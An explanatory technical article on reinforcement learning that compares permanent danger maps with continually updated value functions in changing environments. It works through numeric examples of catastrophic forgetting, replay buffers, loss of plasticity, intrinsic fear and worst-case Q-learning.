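# Permanent danger maps and continually updated value functions in changing environments

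## What is a danger map, and how does it differ from a value function?

A danger map is a stored record in which a learning agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, assigns a level of danger to each state, place or situation. It is separate from the agent's value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from each state. Both are learned from experience, and a designer could use either one to record that a corridor is dangerous. The choice matters most in a nonstationary environment, where transitions, rewards or hazards change over time. A permanent danger map keeps the agent from repeating an accident, but it may still mark the corridor as dangerous long after someone has repaired the floor. A value function that is updated with every new experience can adjust to the repair, but it can also stop reflecting a hazard that is still there.

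### Reward, value and the temporal-difference update

Danger maps and value functions both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some *state* (its position in a building, say), picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a next state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The reward reflects both good and bad events, so a fall down the stairs might count as −100 and a metre of progress as +1.

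The agent's goal is a high *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps shrinks a reward to about a third of its size. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onwards if the agent follows its policy.

Nobody supplies these values, so the agent has to estimate them. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point. It compares two guesses made one step apart. Before the step, the agent's guess is V(s). After the step it has seen a reward r and stands in a new state s′, so it has a slightly better-informed guess, r + γV(s′). The gap between them is the temporal-difference error, and the agent moves its old estimate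 part of the way across it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the *step size*, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on Q-learning, a variant that keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and uses the next action with the highest estimate to form the new guess.

Suppose cell A leads to cell B, where the agent loses one point and the episode ends. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first pass lowers V(B) to −0.2 and leaves V(A) at 0. The second pass lowers V(A) by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, to −0.036. With each pass, the effect of the penalty spreads back one more cell, until the agent has a reason to turn away before it reaches B.

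A value function is useful, but it can hide where the dangers are because it nets good against bad. Without discounting, a cell where the agent loses five points and then gains five has the same value as an empty cell. Values also depend on the policy. If the agent learns to turn away from B at A, V(A) recovers even though B hasn't changed.

### What goes into a danger map

A danger map scores harm separately instead of including it in a value function's sum of expected rewards. Researchers have built such maps under several names. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), the agent keeps a "danger buffer" alongside its ordinary experience store. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the agent adds the last few states before it to the buffer, and a separate model learns to recognise likely danger states. The agent then subtracts a penalty based on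 that model's output from the reward it uses for Q-learning. It therefore stores danger separately but still acts on it through its value estimates.

*Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the danger number more directly. After each run of experience, the agent adjusts D(s), the danger of being in state s, slightly towards a newly calculated figure. To choose an action, it predicts the state each option would lead to and picks the option whose predicted state is least dangerous.

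*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) describes a third design, a detector for the strategy game StarCraft II whose "danger score" is the likelihood of losing the battle from a given state. The system uses the result of each battle to correct the detector. It has to keep doing so even if the game stays the same, because changes in the agent's policy also change the positions from which it tends to lose.

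A danger map need not be permanent, or even slow to change. The StarCraft detector and the function D(s) are running estimates that can be revised as readily as any value function. Storing danger on its own determines what the number measures, but how the number changes over time is a separate design choice.

### Three update rules

Let D be the danger estimate for one grid cell, and let x be the harm the agent just observed there (0 for a safe visit, 1 for a strike).

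A *running average* moves D part of the way towards the observed harm, x. The temporal-difference update has the same form, but it moves the value estimate towards reward plus next value.

A *maximum* replaces D with x when x is larger and otherwise leaves D unchanged, so D can only rise. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, uses this rule in simulations of bodies and machines that wear out. The memory stores the strongest damage signal the agent has received in each situation, and Maass describes the write as "one-shot and permanent". The agent also keeps a separate trace of safe experience, which fades.

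*Decay towards a baseline* needs no observation. At each step, D moves a fraction η of the way towards a neutral baseline b. Störck and colleagues trace the rule to behavioural biology, where models of rodents' choices let the value of every action the animal did not take return gradually towards b, often zero. Because decay only moves D towards b, it must be paired with another rule that adds new dangers.

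Suppose the estimate in one cell is 0.8 and the hazard there has just disappeared. A second cell has no mark, and a new hazard strikes there once. Let α and η both be 0.2 and b be 0.

| Rule | Update | Old mark of 0.8, hazard gone | Unmarked cell after one strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | D ← D + α(x − D) | 0.09 after ten safe visits | 0.2 |
| Maximum | D ← max(D, x) | 0.8 after any number of visits | 1 |
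| Decay towards a baseline | D ← D + η(b − D) | 0.09 after ten steps, with no visit | 0, until another rule writes the strike |

Each safe visit multiplies the average by 0.8, so ten safe visits reduce it from 0.8 to about 0.09. The average also responds slowly to a new hazard, taking eight strikes in a row to rise above 0.8. Changing the step size reduces one of these weaknesses but worsens the other. With a step size of 0.5, a single strike raises the estimate to 0.5, but ten safe visits reduce an estimate of 0.8 almost to zero. With a step size of 0.05, an estimate of 0.8 is still 0.48 after ten safe visits, but a strike from a new hazard raises the estimate only to 0.05.

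In the table, the average and the decayed estimate both reach 0.09, but only the average does so on evidence, from ten safe visits. The decayed estimate falls because ten steps have passed, and it would reach the same figure with the hazard still in place. However, the average changes only when the agent visits the cell, which a high danger estimate discourages. If the agent stays away, the average remains at 0.8, as the maximum does.

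The maximum and the average measure different things. If a hazard strikes on one visit in five, the average stays near 0.2, the expected harm per visit, while the maximum is 1, the worst harm so far. The maximum is more vulnerable to error, because one faulty sensor reading of 1 marks a cell permanently.

Some averages change slowly. If the step size shrinks as 1/n, where n counts the visits, the estimate is the plain mean of everything observed. After 100 visits with a mean of 0.8, ten safe ones lower it only to 0.73. Such an estimate *converges*, meaning that it settles on one answer, which is desirable in a fixed world. A constant step size makes it *track* recent experience instead. Anand and Precup describe how both approaches fall short in a changing world. A converging method blends the values of all the situations it has met and loses precision about the current one, while a tracking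 method overwrites the old values and has to relearn them. They point out that this happens even when a table gives each state its own entry, so it cannot be fully explained by catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. Tracking can also help in a fixed world. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver give a simple stationary problem on which a tracking method can outperform any converging one.

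### How an environment changes

In a nonstationary environment, the transition rule or the reward function can change from one time step to the next. Either change can affect what is dangerous. For example, electrifying a floor changes the reward for standing on it, while ice forming on a floor beside a ledge changes where a step leads.

A hazard can appear in a cell, disappear, move to another cell or return. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed in which most of these changes occur. An agent roams a grid and collects mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Each mushroom vanishes when the agent takes it, and another later grows in the same cell or a random one, depending on the settings. When a poisonous mushroom grows back in the same cell, the hazard has returned, and it harms an agent that has cleared that cell's danger mark. If it grows back elsewhere, the hazard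 has moved, which is worse for a danger map because a single event leaves both a false mark and an unmarked danger.

The pace of change also matters. Tang and colleagues describe abrupt changes, in which the whole reward function switches every so many steps, and slow ones, such as mushrooms losing value as they rot. Störck and colleagues test both kinds. In one environment a car's engine gradually loses power, and in another, where the agent has to pick up one of two boxes, the rewards flip. Change can also be local, as in their example of a factory transport system with many independent carts, each wearing at its own rate according to use. Some entries in a map of such a system would go out of date faster than others, so no single forgetting rate would suit them all.

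Settings also differ in whether the agent can tell when the environment has changed. Anand and Precup call a setting *semi-continual* if the agent can observe the boundaries between tasks, and *continual* if it cannot. Observable changes are much easier to handle because the agent can reset or set aside old estimates at the right moment. Störck and colleagues define an especially hard version, in which a single environment may drift at every time step without the agent's knowledge. A restricted view can have a similar effect. The agent in *Forager* sees only a window around itself, which can make a world with fixed rules seem to change. Similarly, a hazard that follows a strict timetable looks like a change in the environment to an agent that cannot see the clock.

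An estimate is *stale* if it was right when the agent made it but is wrong now because the environment has changed. An estimate that was never right, such as one based on two unlucky visits, is not stale, and neither is the arbitrary number a neural network may produce for a state it has never seen. Stored experiences can also be stale. Many agents train on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences, and samples from before the change push the agent's estimates toward what was right then.

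Störck and colleagues bound the error of an estimate that is never updated. If the true value shifts by at most Δ per step, then after τ steps the error is at most the original error plus Δτ. For example, with Δ = 0.01, an estimate that starts out perfect can be off by as much as 0.5 after fifty steps. The bound is informative for gradual drift, but if a hazard of 0.8 vanishes overnight, Δ has to cover the whole jump, and by the second step the bound exceeds the entire scale.

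### Keeping an estimate and being right

Retention means keeping an observed penalty in memory after the activity that caused it has stopped. Accuracy means that the estimated penalty matches the current environment. An agent can have either without the other, so it can fail by forgetting a correct estimate or by keeping an incorrect one.

| | Agent keeps the danger estimate | Agent loses the danger estimate |
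|---|---|---|
| **Hazard still present** | True warning. Cost: the detour. | Lost true estimate. Cost: the harm again, until the agent relearns. |
| **Hazard gone** | Stale warning. Cost: safe ground and its rewards, for as long as the mark lasts. | Correct all-clear. Cost: nothing now, but a fresh lesson if the hazard returns. |

Maass's simulations give some figures for the two kinds of error. In one, floor layers' knees wear out under heavy work. Workers who responded only to the present signal went back to the heavy work 6.6 times in a working life, while those who remembered what they had felt never did. In another simulation, of a care robot that lifts patients, adding the memory shortened the certified service life from 323 months to 289. The wear had not gone away, so the warning was not strictly stale, but the result illustrates the loss that excess avoidance can cause.

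Whether it is worse to forget a real hazard or to keep avoiding one that is gone depends on the penalties for a strike and a detour. If a strike carries a penalty of 100 and the detour a penalty of 1, avoiding the cell is better as long as the chance that the hazard remains is above 1%, so even a fairly old warning is worth heeding. If the penalty for a strike is only 2, that chance has to exceed 50%. An agent that has forgotten a real hazard discovers its error the next time it enters the cell, while an agent that avoids a hazard that is gone doesn't discover its error because it stays away.

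A test that measures only retention cannot distinguish the two rows of the table, and an agent that never erases anything would pass it perfectly. Anand and Precup treat retention and current accuracy separately, with one theorem about the distance between the agent's estimate and the values of a *past* task and another about the error on the *current* task. Their analysis assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed set, so an old task can always come back and its values are worth keeping. If the old hazard were gone for good, an estimate that stayed close to past values would just be out of date.

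The word "permanent" adds to the confusion, because papers use it for different things. Anand and Precup's "permanent value function" changes, taking a small step towards the latest values each time a task ends. In theory it settles at the average over all tasks, so a state worth −1 in half of the tasks and 0 in the rest would end up at −0.5, which is wrong for every task. The permanent peak in Maass's memory never falls, but the avoidance it produces can, because the agent subtracts recent safe experience from the peak before acting. In the floor-layer simulation's simpler memory, entries do not fade while the worker does something else, but a new day at the same activity overwrites them. Strictly, a permanent record is a danger map whose entries neither fade with time nor fall with later learning. Of the three update rules, only Maass's, which keeps the maximum, produces one.

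## Why does a learning agent forget dangers it has already met?

A learning agent can lose a correct danger estimate in three ways. New experience at the dangerous state can overwrite the estimate. Training on other states can shift it, because a neural network uses the same weights for many states. And once the agent avoids the danger, its replay buffer slowly runs out of examples of it, so training no longer corrects the estimate. Neural networks can also have the opposite problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which they gradually become unable to learn new dangers or unlearn old ones.

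### Overwriting at the same state

Overwriting can happen without a neural network, because a run of safe visits pulls a running average towards zero even if the hazard is still there. Suppose a loose stair gives way on one visit in five, and the agent correctly estimates the risk at 0.2. The next ten visits have about an 11% chance of all being safe. If they are, a step size of 0.2 brings the estimate down to 0.02, although the true risk is still 0.2.

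Alternating between tasks has a similar effect. The McGill University lecture *More on Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* presents an experiment by Anand and Precup on a five-by-five grid with a goal in each corner. The goal rewards change every 50 episodes. An agent using plain temporal-difference learning with a table of predictions starts each new task with the predictions it learned on the last one. As it corrects them, its error on the other tasks rises.

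In a table, though, an agent that stays off the stair keeps its estimate of it.

### Interference through shared weights

A neural network gives no such protection. It describes each state by a set of numbers, called *features*, and combines them using weights that all states share. Two weights are enough to show the problem:

V(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the first feature is 1 in every corridor and the second is 1 only where the floor is wet. A safe, dry corridor then has features (1, 0), and a dangerous, wet one has features (1, 1). With weights (0, −10), the dry corridor has a value of 0 and the wet one has a value of −10, and both values are correct.

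Now the dry corridor starts to lead to a reward, and the agent learns that it is worth 12. Nothing about the wet corridor has changed. The learning rule moves each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's feature:

w ← w + α × error × x

The error is 12. Because the dry corridor's second feature is 0, only the first weight moves. With a step size of 1, the weights become (12, −10), and the two estimates are:

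- dry corridor: 12 × 1 − 10 × 0 = 12
- wet corridor: 12 × 1 − 10 × 1 = +2

The value of the dangerous state, the wet corridor, has risen from −10 to +2 without the agent visiting it. A smaller step size only delays this. With a step size of 0.2, the wet corridor's value turns positive on the agent's ninth visit to the dry corridor.

The agent retains part of the lesson. The second weight is still −10, so the agent still ranks the wet corridor ten points below the dry one. But if the dry corridor is closed and the agent must choose between the wet corridor and waiting, which has features (0, 0) and a value of 0, it will now walk into the wet corridor.

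Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, give the general rule. When the agent trains on state y, the estimate for another state x changes by roughly

α × (error at y) × (overlap between x and y)

In the two-weight example, the overlap is the inner product of the features, 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the whole correction carries over. In a deep network, the overlap depends on how strongly each weight affects both outputs. For the agent to correct errors without forgetting, the overlap should be non-zero when x and y are the same state and zero otherwise.

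A table meets both conditions. It gives each state its own feature, (1, 0) for the dry corridor and (0, 1) for the wet one, so the overlap is zero and the wet corridor's value stays at −10. The agent can still overwrite that value when it visits the wet corridor. However, an agent that slips in one wet corridor learns nothing about the next, because the warning spreads to similar states only through the same overlap that lets good outcomes there erase it.

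The two-weight network can represent the values of both corridors. Weights of (12, −22) give 12 for the dry corridor and −10 for the wet one, and an agent that kept training on both would learn these weights. The agent forgets because its recent data come from only one corridor.

Lan and colleagues show how far interference can spread in a neural network. They trained a network to reproduce a sine curve, then changed the target at one point from −1.0 to −1.5. When the network used ReLU, a standard activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), it learned the new point but the whole curve shifted. When it used their bell-shaped "elephant" function, whose output and slope are both close to zero for most inputs, the change stayed mostly near that point.

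### When danger leaves the training data

A replay buffer counters interference by mixing old experience with new. However, the buffer usually discards its oldest experiences first, as de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) explain in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, and the agent cannot recover them.

After an agent meets a hazard several times and learns to avoid it, every new sample it stores is safe. Suppose its buffer holds the most recent million samples, 100 of them danger samples, and it trains on random batches of 32. Only about one batch in 310 contains a danger sample. After another million steps the buffer contains none, and training on safe states can raise the value of the dangerous state because no danger samples remain to correct it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* describes how the value function then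 stops discouraging the agent from going back. The agent returns, is harmed again, stores new danger samples, and the cycle repeats. A penalty of any size fades this way. The protection from a buffer that keeps every sample also fades, because the share of danger samples shrinks towards zero as safe experience accumulates.

Losing a hazard's samples from the buffer causes forgetting only because the agent can no longer use them to correct interference, where updates for other states change the hazard's learned value. A table would keep its entry for the hazard even if the buffer were empty, because it stores each state's value separately.

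Engineers have encountered this kind of forgetting on laboratory hardware. *Laboratory Experiments of Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Optics Control* (2024) describes a controller for optics that correct distorted light. The controller permanently keeps 20 episodes of early data from when it was trying noisy and often bad actions. If it trained only on recent data, it would eventually forget what lay outside the range of good control and start trying bad actions again.

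Training on more examples of danger does not always improve results. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and tentatively links the crashes to forgetting. Restarting some episodes from situations that had ended badly made the agent more cautious but did not raise its average reward.

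### The 2017 learning-rate experiment

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest early test. The researchers wanted an agent to learn Atari games without ever causing a "catastrophe". In Pong, they defined this as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game but easy to recognise. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, blocked any catastrophic action and gave the agent a penalty for attempting it. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

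The comparison agents received the penalty, but nobody blocked their actions after the human phase. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best possible score, so no gain in score could outweigh a catastrophe. These agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but their catastrophe rate appeared to settle at a low level above zero.

Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have been picking a bad action by chance, since it chose its actions at random according to learned probabilities, or it might have been forgetting. To test these explanations, they counted the catastrophes attempted by the agent that the Blocker was overseeing, with random choice on or off and with the learning rate at its normal value or at zero.

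| Action choice | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Random | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it was still learning led to more catastrophes, so chance was not the main cause. Stopping the learning cut the catastrophe rate to a quarter with random choices and to zero without them. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3.

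The result suggests interference more than overwriting. Each attempt still brought the penalty, so new data about the catastrophic action should have reinforced the agent's avoidance of it. The Pong agent also had no replay buffer to preserve earlier examples, because it used A3C, which learns from short stretches of fresh play. However, the evidence comes from only one game with an artificial hazard, and freezing an agent only preserves the level of safety it has already reached.

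Freezing an agent's learning is also a poor remedy if the environment changes. Tang and colleagues tried this in a *Forager* world where the reward for each colour of mushroom changed every 250,000 steps. Agents frozen after five million steps performed worse than agents that kept learning, and could forage well only on the side of the map that had been good when their learning stopped.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

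Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that forgetting persists in current methods and shows more precisely what delays it. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in a row, with 500,000 steps on each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking spaces. They compared three methods:

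- PPO, which discards its data after each update
- SAC, which keeps a replay buffer of a million samples
- Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it

PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at the first task soon after the second began. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. By then, half of the samples from the first task had left the buffer, and by step 1.5 million none remained. This timing is consistent with the buffer having delayed the forgetting. With the four tasks mixed at random instead, all three methods did about as well as they had on each task alone. As in the two-weight example, the networks had enough capacity for all the tasks and failed because of the order of the data.

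The researchers measured how much success on each earlier task changed between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence. A score of −1 means that a perfect skill was completely lost. PPO averaged −0.904. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, improved this only to −0.764 at best. These figures measure parking success, not danger estimates, and come from five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

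Lan and colleagues point out that an agent can also forget within a single task, because its policy and learning targets keep shifting, and that a large buffer mostly hides this forgetting. They trained deep Q-networks (DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning) on four small tasks with buffers of between 32 and 10,000 samples. As the buffer shrank, performance fell sharply with conventional activation functions but stayed high with the elephant function, which suggests that the network's design matters as well as its data.

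Two gaps in the research particularly affect danger estimates. *Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and Yang, 2026) notes that researchers rarely test sequences of tasks that repeat, although repetition makes forgetting worse. A hazard that comes and goes creates such a sequence. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between the old task and the new one. Designers therefore cannot calculate how much retraining it takes before an agent forgets an old danger.

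### Loss of plasticity

Forgetting means that a network changes too easily. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, as a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn during training. One sign is a dormant unit, which McGill University defines as one active less than 1% of the time. If a unit's output is zero, the weight that carries it forward receives no correction, however large the error.

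Suppose the unit that detects wet floors in the corridor example goes dormant. Both corridors now have features (1, 0), so the network must give them the same value. If nine visits in ten are to the dry corridor, worth 12, and one is to the wet corridor, worth −10, the shared estimate settles near 9.8. The agent can slip any number of times without learning to tell the corridors apart. The same fault can also keep an outdated warning in place, because a network that no longer learns from harm may not learn from safe visits either.

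Changing hazards can cause the problem. The McGill lecture shows a simulated four-legged "ant" walking on ground whose friction keeps changing, and it may slip or fall when friction is low. Standard PPO's performance deteriorates over the run. In the *Forager* world with changing rewards, Tang and colleagues found that PPO got steadily worse with each switch, while DQN declined only slightly. Pulling the weights back towards their initial values stopped PPO's decline. Adding a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, also stopped the decline, and that agent performed nearly as well as a search program with full knowledge of the map.

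The cause of plasticity loss is still in dispute. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* claims to derive two causal mechanisms from theory and offers a remedy for the one in which the gradients that drive learning weaken. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, hold that researchers have found many correlates of plasticity loss but have not clearly identified its causes. They also find that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions has a significant effect. Not every failure to learn comes from lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three control tasks and found that in the hardest settings the main problem was instability in temporal-difference learning.

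Pulling weights back toward their starting values, a cure for lost plasticity, can also make forgetting worse. Suppose the corridor network has the correct weights, (12, −22), both weights started at zero, and each step pulls them 1% of the way back. Visits to the dry corridor keep the first weight near 12, but if the agent avoids the wet corridor, nothing counteracts the pull on the second. After 100 steps, the second weight has shrunk to about −8, and the wet corridor's value has risen from −10 to about +4.

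## Does a separate memory of danger stop the forgetting?

A separate memory of danger can stop an agent from repeating a mistake. In at least one simple simulated task, a method called *intrinsic fear* prevented the mistake completely, while an ordinary value function kept failing. Intrinsic fear permanently stores examples of danger and uses them to correct the value function whenever the agent nears a catastrophe. An older rule, worst-case Q-learning, makes the value function itself permanent by never lowering an estimated cost. However, the main experiments with intrinsic fear and its successors all used hazards whose rules stayed the same, so they tested whether an agent can keep a correct warning but not how it handles an outdated one.

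### How intrinsic fear works

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016 and revised in 2018, adds a second neural network, the *fear model*, to a deep Q-network (DQN). The fear model estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The agent only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, such as the loss of a life in a game, so the designer doesn't need to know where the dangers are.

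The agent trains both networks as it plays:

1. It stores every experience in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When a catastrophe happens, it copies the last few states before it into a *danger buffer*. The number of states it copies is the *fear radius*.
3. It copies the earlier states of the episode into a *safe buffer*. If the episode was shorter than the fear radius, all of its states go into the danger buffer.
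4. After every step, it trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
5. It trains the Q-network on samples from the replay buffer, with a penalty for entering states that the fear model rates as dangerous.

The penalty enters through the learning target, the number towards which the agent moves its estimate. In ordinary Q-learning, the target is the reward plus the highest estimate available in the next state. Intrinsic fear subtracts a third term (the paper's formula leaves out discounting):

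y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. If the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 50, λ is 40 and the fear model gives the next state a 0.5 chance of leading to catastrophe, the target falls from 51 to 31. If the step ends in the catastrophe itself, the target is the reward minus λ. The researchers raised λ gradually from zero because they found this made training more stable.

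The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of each batch is also reserved for danger states, so a batch of 32 always contains 16 of them, however much safe experience the agent has gathered. With an ordinary replay buffer, their share of each batch would shrink as safe experience accumulated.

The Q-network can still forget a cliff once steps near the edge have left its replay buffer, because the fear model's penalty applies only to steps in the buffer. But when the agent drifts back into the danger zone, the fear model lowers the learning target at the first dangerous state, several steps before the fall. The agent relearns to avoid the cliff from this penalty, so it doesn't have to fall again.

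A separate memory of danger only works if the danger zone includes states from which the agent can still avoid the catastrophe. The researchers found that when the fear radius was too small, the fear model flagged only states where the catastrophe was already inevitable, and the method didn't seem to help.

### What the experiments found

The researchers designed a toy problem, *Adventure Seeker*, to expose the forgetting. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each turn it moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so higher is better, but a player who passes either end falls off and the episode ends. The solution is simply to go right when below some height and left when above it.

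An ordinary DQN quickly learned a good policy, then lost it with more training. It ended up moving right from every position and went off the top. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the reward, which keeps rising up to the edge.

They compared ordinary DQNs with intrinsic-fear DQNs on this problem, Cart-Pole, and three Atari games. Cart-Pole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it.

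| Environment | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Intrinsic fear compared with an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 | No falls after the first 14 runs; the ordinary DQN kept falling periodically |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | 20 | Far better; the ordinary DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 | Higher reward, similar rate of catastrophes |
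| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 | Higher reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | Losing a life | 5 | Learned to cross the road; the ordinary DQN earned nothing |

The two toy problems provide the best evidence about forgetting, because in them the ordinary agent learned to avoid the catastrophe and then went back to it. Freeway provides very little evidence, because the ordinary DQN scored no points in a few thousand episodes and so had no skill to lose. Intrinsic fear helped there by speeding up the initial learning. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear lost lives about as often as the one without it. The researchers suggest that it may have been trading lives for points, which is possible whenever the penalty is finite. The fear factor was 0.5 in the Atari games and 40 in Adventure Seeker, where the most a player can earn in one turn is 1.

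The fear radius matters a lot in Cart-Pole. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero probability for only the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the warning grew as the danger approached. The researchers then set the radius to 20.

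They also tried the simpler remedy of training a single network more often on catastrophic states, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent seems to need a danger zone as well as a memory of the catastrophes. That is plausible, since replaying a fall mainly teaches the agent about the last step before it, but they report the comparison in only a couple of sentences.

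The hazards never changed in any of the five environments. Cars and asteroids move, but the agent sees their positions, and it always loses a life in a collision.

### What the guarantee depends on

Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it could make the agent's policy worse. The paper's first theorem limits the damage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. An agent that finds the best policy for the penalised rewards then gives up at most λε of average reward in the original task:

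loss in average return ≤ λε

The proof first applies the penalty to the original best policy. The penalty is at most λ and applies for a fraction ε of the time, so it lowers that policy's score by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as well. Removing the penalty can only raise that second policy's score, so its return is within λε of the best possible.

With the Atari fear factor of 0.5 and a best policy that enters the danger zone 1% of the time, the bound is 0.005, or half a percent of the highest possible average reward. Suppose the danger then disappears, but the fear model keeps marking the zone, and the best route now runs through it 40% of the time. The bound becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, forty times as large. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees much less. The original bound was small only because the best policy rarely entered the danger zone,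 and that depends on the danger staying where it was.

How much reward the agent loses depends on its alternatives. Suppose the route through the old danger zone earns 0.8 per step but appears to earn 0.6 because of the penalty. If the best detour earns 0.65, the agent takes it and loses 0.15 per step for as long as the mark lasts. If the best detour earns only 0.55, the agent still goes through the zone and loses nothing.

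A small fear factor therefore lets an agent rediscover safe ground when the gain is large enough, but it also lets the agent enter a zone that is still dangerous. A large fear factor can keep the agent out of a zone that has become safe. With the factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the route through the old zone would appear to earn 0.8 − 16, and the agent would prefer any detour, however poor. Even in a fixed world, the bound at that setting is informative only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone. Above 2.5%, the bound exceeds the whole range of possible rewards.

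The second theorem deals with mistakes in the fear model. The loss they cause shrinks towards zero as the number of training samples grows, and it increases with the fear factor and with the model's VC dimension, a measure of how complex the patterns it can fit are. The proof contains a constant of 3,200, so the theorem is useful mainly as a statement about the long run. For a model with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound on the error rate stays above 100% until the agent has more than 3.2 million samples. The theorem also assumes that there is one true fear model to learn. An appendix adds a term for changes in the agent's policy, which alter the states it visits, but none for changes in the hazard. After a repair, the old danger examples stay in the buffer with the wrong labels.

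New safe examples can only partly outweigh them. Let p be a state's share of the danger buffer and q its share of the safe buffer. A fear model that fitted its half-and-half batches perfectly would give

F(s) = p / (p + q)

If one stretch of corridor makes up 20% of the danger buffer and none of the safe buffer, F is 1. If that stretch becomes safe and the agent crosses it until it makes up 5% of the safe buffer, F falls only to 0.8. F reaches 0.5 when the stretch makes up 20% of the safe buffer, and it can never reach zero while the old examples remain in the danger buffer. Balancing the batches keeps rare dangers from being diluted, but it also preserves outdated ones.

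The agent may not even collect the safe examples. In the paper's text, it adds states to the safe buffer when a catastrophe occurs, so it would stop adding evidence of safety once it stopped having catastrophes. In the pseudocode, however, it adds states during ordinary play once enough steps have passed without a catastrophe.

### A value function whose costs can only rise

Intrinsic fear keeps a permanent store of examples beside a value function that still changes. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, built the permanence into the value function. His method is a version of Q-learning that looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost instead of the lowest average cost. Written in terms of costs, the update is:

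Q(s, a) ← max[Q(s, a), c + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost the agent has just incurred, and the minimum selects the lowest-cost action in the next state. The update has no step size, and the estimate can only rise.

This resembles the maximum rule for a danger map, but it also passes danger back to earlier states. In the earlier example, cell A leads to cell B, where the agent loses one point, and γ is 0.9. The first pass sets the estimate at B to 1, and the second sets the estimate for moving from A to B to 0.9, whereas temporal-difference learning moved A's value by only 0.036. Later safe visits never lower either estimate. The estimates also have to start low, since the agent can never correct one that starts too high.

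Taking the minimum over actions keeps the danger from spreading too far. If A also has a safe exit, the lowest penalty among the actions at A is still zero, so the cells before A stay unmarked. A fear radius is cruder because it marks the last few states before an accident even if the agent could still have turned away.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces Heger's example of how an average can mislead. One policy has an average return of 311 and another has 310, each plus the same small discounted amount. Ordinary Q-learning selects the first, even though its return can fall to 44 while the second always earns 310. Selecting the policy with the better worst case lowers the average return by one point but avoids a possible loss of 266.

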